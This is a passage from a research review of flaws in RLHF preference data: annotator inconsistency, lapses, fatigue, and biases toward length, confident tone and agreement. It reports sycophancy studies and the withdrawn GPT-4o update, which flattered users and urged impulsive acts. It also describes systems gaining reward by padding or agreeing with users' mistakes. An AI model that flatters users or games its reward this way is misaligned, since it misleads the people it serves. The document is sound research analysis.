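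| Constructed preference | 14 | 87 and 54 for a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Confusion or carelessness | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | 63 and 85 for agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person |

The 57% figure covers only cases whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so it isn't an estimate of the share of all annotations that are non-attitudes. Kirk and colleagues had made a similar check without this restriction. They also happened to find 44 cases, mostly ones in which two models had given a person the same reply, and the two scores differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. In nearly all of these cases, both replies answered the same prompt, so the person could see that they matched, which makes this a weak test of stability over time. Some of the later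 study's cases may have the same problem, because after the first turn of a conversation PRISM participants rated two replies from the same model together, and those replies could be identical.

The classification depends heavily on what the researchers thought a person could plausibly have a preference about. They could think of no reason to prefer one routine greeting to another, so they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. The close match between content and classification therefore largely follows from how they classified the cases, though they present it as evidence that their categories are meaningful. But someone might find a cheerful reply to "Hello" pleasant at one moment and irritating at another. The researchers acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same scores.

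### Are inconsistent annotators more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that less consistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful, a difference that would not appear if inconsistency were only random noise. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and compared how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied within random groups of that person's scores. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Across all annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and mean harm rating was −0.65.

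But PluriHarms mixes mild and serious prompts on similar subjects, so a person's scores can vary within a theme without that person giving two answers to the same question. Someone who gives a low score to a question about research on self-harm and a high score to a request for methods will look inconsistent on this measure, while someone who gives both a 90 will look consistent. The correlation may simply mean that people who react to the subject are stricter than people who react to the particular request.

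The paper also states that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but this figure appears to be the sum of two separate results. The researchers simulated majority verdicts by repeatedly drawing five annotators, with a score of 50 as the boundary between harmless and harmful. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Even the 11.3% may overstate the effect of inconsistency, because drawing from a random half would also change some verdicts in a dataset with so many borderline prompts.

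### Choice blindness

Choice blindness is a failure to notice that someone has swapped your choice for the option you rejected. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same swap with RLHF data. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained half of their choices on a separate page. That page showed an answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one," but four times per person it was the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none.

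Some participants defended an answer they had not chosen when it was swapped in for the one they had. One had picked an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped-in answer as "specific and accurate" although it described Lucifer as a planet. Of the participants' justifications, 21% fitted only the swapped-in answer, while 34.5% fitted the answer they had originally picked, even though it was no longer on the screen. Most of the rest were too vague to match to either. Language models classified the justifications, with manual checks.

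The 91% makes the evidence against settled preferences look stronger than it is. To report a swap, a person has to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they picked, read the new page carefully and be willing to tell the website it is wrong. Someone with a firm preference could fail at any of these. Nine people who reported none of their swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The swaps also came after participants made their choices, so 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. A better test would be to show people the same pair again and see whether they choose the same answer, but Wu leaves this to future work.

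The study does show that a person's written explanation of a preference is poor evidence that they ever held it. Wu also cites experiments in which people who were misled about which face they had chosen went on to favor the false choice in later decisions, which a fixed reward function cannot explain. These experiments also suggest that an annotation website could influence people's later answers by reminding them of earlier ones.

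### Noise, weak preferences or inattention

These findings alone don't rule out the standard approach. Thurstone built a theory of measurement on the fact that people change their answers, and a person who picks A on 75% of occasions has a measurable, if weak, preference for it. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a preference can be reasonable, but they reply that the same 75% can arise when nobody has the weak preference that the learner infers. Half the annotators might always choose A while the other half have no view and pick at random. Or everyone might choose A under one wording of the question and B under another, with the first wording used three times as often.

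A richer model could give each annotator or each question its own level of noise. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this might describe much of the inconsistency, but they argue that each cause needs a different remedy. A designer should discard non-attitudes, find a better way to ask when people are constructing their preferences, and rewrite the question if people are misreading it. Adding a noise parameter does none of this. They also argue that ordinary noise models cannot handle errors that lean in one direction, as the milder ratings from inconsistent annotators seem to. That argument relies on the doubtful link between consistency and strictness. The shift between the two reactor prompts is better support, but it comes from only one pair of prompts.

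Inattention is harder to rule out. Ghafouri and colleagues write that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, but give no supporting analysis. They found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in their within-theme measure, and that the theme mattered more than the individual. This counts against the idea that a few careless people cause the problem, but anyone's attention can wander. Someone with firm views on important topics could still produce scores of 10, 50 and 100 by moving a slider carelessly after a greeting.

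Repeating more questions would help and is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. Repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch very unreliable annotators but not to rank the others. Someone who agrees with themselves 80% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 65% to 95% on 20 repeats.

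## What do inattention and fatigue do to the labels?

Someone with a firm preference can still give an answer that has nothing to do with it, because they clicked the wrong button, lost their place or stopped reading an hour ago. The usual model treats such a lapse as a coin flip that happens with a fixed probability e, whatever the options are:

P(A chosen over B) = (1 − e) × L + e/2

L is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability. An annotator who always clicks the left-hand option produces the same kind of data as one who flips a coin, as long as the website puts the options in random order.

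### Errors on easy comparisons

The model comes from psychophysics, the study of how well people detect and compare things like lights and sounds. As the difference between two things becomes obvious, people's accuracy levels off slightly below 100%. *Psychophysical measurements in children* gives the example of a 5% lapse rate, which caps accuracy at 97.5% because half of the answers given during lapses are correct by chance. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* describes the effect as a vertical compression of the whole accuracy curve.

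Christiano and colleagues brought the same idea into reward learning in 2017. They reasoned that people have a constant chance of making an error, which "doesn't decay to 0" as the difference in reward becomes extreme. They assumed a rate of 10%, and although they published tests that removed other parts of the system one at a time, they didn't report removing this one. Psychophysicists often assume a lower rate, such as the 2% used in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*. But *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* notes that lapses are negligible only in highly trained observers and can be much more common in complicated tasks. Comparing two long chatbot answers is a complicated task, so 10% is not an unreasonable guess.

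Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator facing a reward gap of 5 picks the worse option about once in 150 comparisons. If the annotator lapses 10% of the time and chooses at random, this rises to about once in 18. Lapses make little difference on close comparisons, because the annotator would often have picked the lower-reward option anyway. A learner that ignores lapses therefore underestimates large gaps far more than small ones.

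| True gap | Better option chosen, no lapses | Better option chosen, 10% lapses | Gap learned if lapses are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 90.7% | 2.28 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% | 2.82 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95.0% | 2.94 |

The estimated gap cannot exceed 2.94, however large the true gap is. The options stay in the right order, but an agent usually chooses plans by their total reward, and the totals can be ranked wrongly. Suppose annotators have compared each of two outcomes with a neutral one, and the true gaps are 5 and 1. One plan leads to the first outcome once, and another leads to the second outcome four times. The first plan is better, by 5 to 4. With the learned rewards, the totals are 2.8 and 3.5, so random errors in the labels have made the second plan look better.

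The same thing happens with risks. A gamble with a 20% chance of losing 5 and an 80% chance of gaining 1 is worth −0.2 on average, but under the learned rewards it is worth about +0.14, so an agent trained on them would take it. A chatbot that gives one answer per prompt doesn't add up gains in quite this way, but training averages its reward over many prompts. Training could therefore still favor a style that is slightly more pleasing most of the time over one that avoids rare disasters.

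Other comparisons can reduce the error. If the data also contains outcomes worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, the learner can value the outcome worth 5 by adding up five one-point differences, which gives about 4.4 instead of 2.8. A reward model fitted to both kinds of comparison would give a value between the two. If annotators compared the two whole plans, most would choose the better one. The problem is worst when people see only fragments that differ greatly in value.

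A learner that includes the correct lapse rate in its formula recovers the true gaps. If the rate it assumes is too high, it overestimates them. For example, if the learner assumes 10% and the true rate is 2%, it estimates a gap of 3 as 4.9. With the same rates, a gap of 5 has no finite estimate, because people choose the better option 98% of the time and the learner's formula allows at most 95%.

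### The simulated annotators of B-Pref

Researchers usually study how errors affect a trained agent by using simulated annotators, because these are free and have a known reward function. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes six kinds of simulated annotator that many later studies have copied or adapted.

| Simulated annotator | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the segment with the higher reward |
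| Random | Picks according to the Bradley–Terry model |
| Mistaken | Picks the higher reward, but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one, so the end of the clip counts most |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if neither segment earns enough reward |
| Tie-marking | Calls the segments equal if their rewards are close |

The mistaken annotator's flip rate of 10% corresponds to a lapse rate of 20%, because an annotator who lapses guesses at random and still picks the intended answer half the time. Oddly, this annotator is right 90% of the time whether the segments are nearly identical or completely different, so its answers to any one pair don't show how far apart the segments are.

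Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. One was an update of the 2017 method that left out its allowance for lapses. Both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tie-marking annotators, but often badly with the random and mistaken ones. On the harder walking task, the skipping and tie-marking annotators were more useful than the perfect one, which suggests that letting people decline a comparison does little harm.

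The learner did poorly with the random annotator even though this annotator follows exactly the formula that the learner assumed. Noisy labels on a limited budget were enough to cause poor results without any misspecification, so leaving lapses out of the formula can't fully explain the problems with the mistaken annotator.

Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which replaces each recorded 1 or 0 with a slightly less extreme number, but it did not help. The lapse model suggests that this is because lapses have already pushed the choice frequencies towards 50%, and smoothing pushes them further in the same direction.

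Later simulations have confirmed that some algorithms are fragile. In *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), a standard method succeeded at one robot task only 16% of the time when 10% of the labels were flipped. But a flip rate doesn't show which comparisons people get wrong, and this may matter as much as how many they get wrong.

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) used a small vision-language model as the annotator in a pole-balancing game. It gave the wrong answer in 46% of comparisons, and most of its errors were on images that looked alike. The agent still learned to play fairly well, scoring −201, whereas one trained with the same share of errors spread at random scored −2,237, as we would expect from the argument about easy comparisons. With a larger model that made only 7% errors,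 however, random errors did less damage than the model's own, though this result comes from a single run.

Li and colleagues also simulated an annotator that errs only on pairs that the current reward model scores as nearly equal. These errors were generally more harmful than random ones, except on one of three walking and running tasks. However, the simulated annotator gave the wrong answer to every pair whose score difference fell below a threshold, while a person who can't tell two clips apart would be right about half the time. The result therefore may not show that people's errors on close comparisons are more harmful than random errors.

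None of these simulations was based on measurements of people. In the original 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, real contractors did better than the simulations might suggest. On most of the robot tasks, human labels were 50% to 100% as efficient as error-free synthetic ones. On Atari games, a set of human labels often did about as well as a synthetic set 40% smaller. Carelessness is one possible reason for the shortfall, but contractors also disagreed with one another and worked at uneven rates. Each task had only one run with human labels, and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the robots.

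### Measuring fatigue

The lapse model assumes a constant lapse rate, but an annotator's rate presumably rises with fatigue. If it rises from 0 to 20% over a long session, a true gap of 2 would look like 2 at the start and 1.4 at the end. In RLHF, later comparisons often involve outputs from a better-trained version of the system. Fatigue could therefore make the differences between good outputs look smaller than those between bad ones, even if they are not.

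Much of the research that mentions fatigue assumes it rather than measuring it. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), for instance, simulates annotators whose performance drops by 2% at each of a series of thresholds. Measuring fatigue requires a record of who gave each label and when, which public datasets often lack.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) tracks agreement among three students, all native speakers of Setswana, who labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to determine. After a training round, they labelled seven batches of 500 between March and May. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

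The researchers looked for signs of autopilot, in which an annotator stops thinking and keeps giving the same label. The average length of a run of identical labels rose from 1.4–1.5 in the training round to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The trend was clear for two of the three students and weak for the third. Runs of five or more became more common for the same two students from the fifth batch onward, as agreement fell.

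The longer runs suggest inattention, but attentive annotators could produce them too. If tweets arrive in random order and an attentive annotator uses the three main labels in the proportions of the final dataset, the average run is about 1.6 tweets. For an attentive annotator who judges 60% of a batch neutral, 35% negative and 5% positive, the average is 1.9. A change in the tweets, or in where a student drew the line between neutral and negative, could therefore produce much of the same trend. Most disagreements were about that line, with 1,448 conflicts between pairs of annotators, compared with 420 between positive and neutral.

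Labeling speed was a poor indicator of label quality. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but most of the speedup came early, while agreement was still high. Students also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others. Discarding fast answers would have removed good labels and kept bad ones.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time share a context and a level of energy, and they recommend shorter annotation windows.

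A less flattering explanation is that the annotators conferred. Three people can label 901 tweets within a minute of one another only if they move through the list almost in step, so they may well have been sitting together. The software hid their labels from each other but couldn't stop them from talking. The gaps between annotators were also much longer in the later batches, so their effect is hard to separate from that of weeks of work. The study gives good evidence that quality can deteriorate during a project and that an overall agreement figure, here 0.76, can hide the decline. With three annotators and no repeated tweets, it can't show how much of the decline was due to fatigue. Agreement also fell across batches in an earlier project on Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, which Abdulmumin and colleagues cite, but nobody investigated the cause.

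### Strain that many annotators share

Tiredness might change what people prefer, as well as how carefully they report it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that annotators under sustained stress come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation over answers that move on to advice. The stress might come from reading about abuse or suicide during the comparisons, or carry over from other work if the same people spend part of their week screening violent material.

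This is a hypothesis that no one has confirmed. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, with little direct evidence about people who rank chatbot answers. The proposal's numbers are illustrative, but they show how such an effect would differ from lapses.

Suppose strain affects 20% of the labels and raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points in those labels. The share of all labels that favor the comforting answer then rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%, and the learned gap moves by 0.12. Lapses would have left a 50/50 comparison unchanged. More data doesn't remove the shift, because the extra labels contain it too.

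The effect on the trained system can be larger than the size of the reward shift suggests. Under the usual training objective, the odds of one answer over another change by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the earlier model. With λ at 0.1, the odds of the comforting answer over the alternative are multiplied by 3.3. This is the theoretical optimum for one pair of answers, and real training may fall well short of it.

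If stress pushes all annotators in the same direction, averaging their labels doesn't remove the shift, even if their states are completely independent. Correlation between their states, which can arise when annotators at the same company are stressed at the same time, makes a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. Nobody has measured the real correlation.

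The most direct test would check whether annotators' preference for validating answers grows with the amount of distressing material they have read. This test needs records that only AI companies and their contractors have, and it would have to rule out changes in the mix of tasks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan a pilot study on public models, but it tests only whether the researchers' measures of comforting language work. A warm chatbot is weak evidence about its annotators' mood, because the company may have wanted it to be warm.

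### What attention checks catch

Carelessness seems to be common among people who do small online tasks for pay, judging by how many participants the researchers had to exclude from the driving study and the delivery game. Those rates don't apply directly to RLHF contractors, who may have more training and more to lose.

We also can't infer how often annotators are careless from the noise in a dataset. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, but also points out that a label that looks wrong may come from someone who honestly disagrees.

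An attention check, which psychophysicists call a catch trial, avoids this problem by asking a question with an obvious answer. Since a careful person almost never gets it wrong, the error rate on two-option checks should be half the lapse rate. Someone who answers everything at random has about one chance in a thousand of passing ten of them.

Occasional lapses are much harder to catch. An annotator with a 10% lapse rate has a 60% chance of passing all ten checks. Excluding everyone who fails a check would remove the other 40% of these annotators, although nine in ten of their answers are careful. Adding checks helps only slowly. The children in *Psychophysics with children* each had 16 catch trials, so each error raised a child's estimated lapse rate by 12.5 percentage points.

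A wrong answer to an easy question isn't always a lapse. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* argues that some apparent lapses are attempts to find out what the other option leads to. This seems less likely for annotators, who usually get no feedback. But the paper also warns that people can fail the easiest questions in a test because they can't see the difference between the options, and this could easily happen to an annotator who doesn't understand the subject.

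Some bad work passes nearly every check. People may recognise the checks and concentrate only on them. Others may read closely enough to reject an absurd answer but skim when both answers look reasonable, as they usually do in RLHF. Someone who pastes each comparison into a chatbot will probably pass the checks and give consistent answers, but the labels will record the chatbot's preferences. Because they are paying attention, strained annotators of the kind Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe could also pass.

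Having an expert review ordinary labels is more realistic but inefficient. Liu and colleagues assume that an annotator either judges each item carefully or guesses at random, which is equivalent to the lapse model. They calculate how many labels even an ideal test would need to tell a fully careful annotator from one who sometimes guesses. On three of four preference datasets it would need 100 to 500, because careful people disagree with each other on most of the comparisons. To check someone who labels 1,000 items a week, the expert would have to review 10 to 50% of that week's labels.

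Repeating questions to the same person avoids the need for an expert, though it introduces an ambiguity of its own. In the model of Liu and colleagues, a person with a lapse rate e who has no firm answer to a share d of the questions repeats their answer with probability

1/2 + (1 − e)(1 − d)/2

Someone who lapses 20% of the time but has a firm answer to every question will repeat 90% of their answers, as will someone who never lapses but has no firm answer to a fifth of the questions. Attention checks can help to separate them because only the first person should fail any, though that person would still pass a set of ten about a third of the time. The inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues report among people who pass such checks would therefore suggest unsettled views, but it could also come from lapses.

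## Which features of an answer or a question push choices in one direction?

A confounder is anything that shifts recorded choices but isn't part of what the designer thinks they measure, such as length when annotators are supposed to pick the more accurate answer. How much harm it does depends mainly on whether the reward model's input contains information about it.

### Confounders inside and outside the text

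Suppose annotators treat appearing on the left as worth 1 extra unit of reward. If one answer is better by 2 units, they choose it 95% of the time when it is on the left and 73% of the time when it is on the right. If the designer randomises the order, they choose it 84% of the time on average, and the learner estimates the gap as 1.67 instead of 2. Randomising turns the bias into noise that favours neither answer, and the reward model cannot learn to reward the left-hand side because its input doesn't include an answer's position. A designer who records the order can recover the full gap by adding a term for position to the choice formula.

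Randomising the order of the answers does not remove the effects of length, formatting, a confident tone or agreement with the reader, because these are part of the answers themselves. The reward model's input includes these features, and it predicts choices better if it rewards them. More data of the same kind only makes its estimate of their effect more precise.

For example, suppose annotators' choices depend on accuracy plus 0.5 for every extra 100 words. A chatbot in training can make an answer more accurate by 1 unit or add 400 words of padding, which is worth 2, so it gains more from the padding. The reward model still predicts the annotators' choices correctly, since they would choose the padded answer over the more accurate one 73% of the time.

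Even if this bias is small in the original data, it could matter after training. If two equally accurate answers differ by 50 words, annotators pick the longer one only 56% of the time. But a chatbot can add far more than 50 words, and adding words is easier than improving accuracy. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers were on average only slightly longer than rejected ones, and that length alone could not distinguish the two. This is weak evidence about what a system would do after training on such choices.

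### Length

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of length by making the worse answer longer and asking some of the same practising lawyers to choose again. A language model had written answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, called excellent, good and intermediate. The better answer in a pair was almost always longer, so the lawyers could have been choosing it for its length. For a follow-up, the model rewrote the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one by about as many words as it had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers then made 300 new comparisons. They chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the rewrite.

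If quality and length each add a fixed amount to the reward gap, these figures imply that quality adds about 0.30 and length about 0.56. Yang and colleagues make a similar calculation and link about 66% of the excellent answers' original advantage to length. But the model may have added useful legal points when it made the answers longer, and Yang and colleagues accept that the lawyers could have been responding to that substance.

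How much the answers differed in length seemed to matter little. In the original comparisons, the better answer won 64% of the time when the difference was up to 337 words, and 66% of the time when it was more than 961 words. The lawyers may have responded mainly to which answer was longer, so a fixed bonus per 100 words is a simplification.

*BA-DPO* (2026) shows the effect on trained models. Direct preference optimisation on MultiPref, a dataset of human choices, made a small model's answers 96 tokens (typically words or parts of words) longer and a larger model's 68 tokens longer. An existing method of correcting for length removed 77 to 89% of the increase, but it overcorrected the bias and left both models with a slight bias towards shorter answers. Another method, designed to protect groups that an average would neglect, changed neither the length nor the bias. It relies on disagreement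 between annotators, so it can't detect a bias they all share.

### Tone, and the side effects of penalising length

*Preference learning in shades of gray* also found that chosen answers expressed slightly more joy and love, and slightly less anger, than rejected ones. The evidence on confident tone comes from an experiment meant to fix a different problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a public reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token.

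| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Without the length penalty, training barely changed confidence or accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues argue that penalising length discourages hedging, so the system earns its reward by sounding sure. The rise in confidence is small, though, and some of the lost accuracy could come from having less room to work out an answer. The experiment also measures what a reward model rewards, so it doesn't show that people choose the more assertive of two answers with the same content.

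A length penalty could also encourage agreement. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts by people who, according to other users, had behaved badly. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. In the training experiment, however, the penalty did not significantly affect how often the system gave in to users.

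Standard tests could miss such side effects. Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, but the trained system then writes different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on the fixed set can always show whether a correction removed a bias, replaced it with another, or overcorrected, even if the tester knows the true reward. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none was reported with enough information to tell these outcomes apart.

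### Agreement with the user

Annotators seem to encourage sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when the user is wrong. In 2024 Sharma and colleagues analysed human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically how such a bias passes from annotators' choices into the trained system.

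Suppose a prompt contains a false belief and the system agrees with it in a share p of its answers before training. Training with a drift penalty of strength λ ideally multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, e^(reward/λ), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rate of agreement then changes by

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average weight of the agreeing answers, m₀ is the average weight of the correcting ones, and Z is the average weight of all answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

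If annotators choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 62% of the time, the learned reward gap is about 0.5. A system that agreed with the false belief in 20% of its answers before training would then do so in 40% afterward with λ at 0.5, and in 65% with λ at 0.25. Already answering correctly most of the time gives considerable protection, since a system that agreed in 1% of its answers would rise to only 2.7% with λ at 0.5.

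When optimisation is weak, only the average rewards matter, but when it is strong, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.5 and the tenth scores 3. Agreeing answers then score 0.15 lower on average. Weak optimisation (λ = 10) makes agreement slightly less common, but stronger optimisation (λ = 1) makes it more common, because the rare high-scoring agreeing answers get much more weight.

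Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap back to the annotators. For every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they convert the share of people who choose the agreeing one into log-odds, then average the results. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and data is unlimited, the learned reward is higher on average for agreeing answers exactly when this number is positive. It can be negative even if annotators lean towards agreement in most pairs. For example, if they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average is about −0.11. When choices don't follow the model, a positive average still leads to a higher reward for agreement if it is large enough compared with the model's errors.

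Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added remarks such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was wrong. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of questions. They then had a language model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

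The reward therefore favoured correction on most questions, and optimising it reduced sycophancy there. The experiment also starts with reward models that are already trained, so the link to annotators depends on the theorem and on earlier findings such as Sharma's. An annotator might choose the agreeing answer because it seems kinder to the user or because the annotator shares the mistake. In the second case, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

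### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift.

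OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the user data. Its release process had no test for sycophancy.

The user trial could not provide an independent check on the ratings used in training. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, they will probably also prefer a chatbot that does so. The case also fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT users do. But OpenAI changed several things at once, including the system's use of memory, and described its explanation as an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed only the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

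### Knowing that an AI will learn from the answer

The question can also shift choices, even if the options stay the same. Annotators usually know that an AI system will learn from their answers. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) used the ultimatum game to test whether knowing this changes people's choices. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The researchers recruited 217 people to respond to 24 offers of $1 to $6, and told about half of them that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session.

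People who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers ($3 or less) than people who did not (p = 0.01), a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation. They might have been trying to get better offers later, so a second experiment with 339 people included a group who believed that only others would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to face the AI themselves. Both groups rejected them more often than people who had heard nothing about training, by roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation.

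Acting on principle cost participants little in this game. Their bonus was 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents. The training groups, but not the control group, also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, so some of the effect could come from feeling watched.

The change in behaviour can last. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), the same researchers invited people back and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one earlier still rejected more unfair offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, found that the effect depends on reading the details. Most participants agreed to let an AI learn from their choices without reading how it would do so, and they behaved like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the information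 rejected more unfair offers, although people who choose to read it may differ in other ways.

If the same thing happens in RLHF, annotators may choose the answer they think an AI ought to give over the one they would find most useful. This is an extrapolation, because participants in these studies did not compare chatbot answers. A designer might welcome the shift. But if every annotator knows the purpose of the work, the size of the effect can't be estimated from the labels, because the dataset includes no annotators who were unaware of the purpose.

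### Causal approaches

A standard reward model learns which features go together with being chosen. Causal methods ask what people would choose if someone changed one feature and left the rest alone. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat a prompt and its two answers like a treatment in a medical trial, and the choice like the patient's outcome. The data can then answer the causal question if four assumptions hold:

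- The label records what this person would choose when shown this pair.
- Nothing unrecorded affects both which pairs a person sees and how they choose.
- A limited set of features captures everything in the text that affects the choice.
- Every combination of those features can occur in the data.

The second assumption often fails when people write their own prompts. Doctors, for example, may ask more specialised questions than other people and prefer more technical answers. A reward model could learn that technical answers are better for specialised questions, and then favour a technical answer even when a worried patient asks the same question. Assigning prompts to annotators at random would break the link between annotators' preferences and the prompts they judge.

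The fourth assumption is difficult because good qualities tend to occur together. Complete answers, for instance, are rarely short. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this problem using a dataset that scores answers for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated artificial choices that gave instruction-following three times as much weight as truthfulness, and varied how strongly the two scores correlated in the training data.

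| Correlation in training | Accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation | Accuracy on pairs with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following in the full dataset is 0.63. The reward model does much worse when a truthful answer ignores the instructions or a false one follows them, and a test on similar data would hardly reveal this problem. Training can produce such answers if there is an easy way to raise one quality without the other.

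They also used a dataset in which annotators judged some conversations for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and added artificial labels for how each conversation would be judged under the other goal. When the training data paired each goal only with its own kind of prompt, every model they tried was right less than 55% of the time on the other kind. Mixing the prompts improved accuracy, as did a training method that discouraged the model from using the type of prompt as a clue. But these models were given the goal behind each label, which real datasets seldom record.

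*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026), a review, mentions another approach based on instrumental variables. An instrument is something that changes which answers people see but affects their choices in no other way. With this approach, the designer doesn't need to record every confounder but has to find something that meets this condition.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar would rather change how the data is collected, deliberately varying one feature at a time. A dataset of short complete answers and long incomplete ones would show how much length affects choices, but the designer would still have to decide whether to remove that effect.

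### When the confounder may be a real preference

Some readers want a longer or warmer answer, and correcting for that preference would make the system worse for them. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) found that longer answers were more likely to win comparisons, but its grading rules explicitly called for completeness and context, which take more words, so some of those wins may have been deserved. In *BA-DPO*, treating every win by the longer answer as bias gave an estimated length effect of 0.99, while the paper's own method, which allows for some wins being deserved, estimated it at between 0.69 and 0.81.

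Whether a feature is a confounder depends on what the choices are supposed to measure. Warmth, for example, is part of the measurement if the designer wants to know which answer people enjoy reading, but a confounder if the designer wants to know which answer is correct. Several experiments could show what people are responding to, but none can settle what the designer should want to know.

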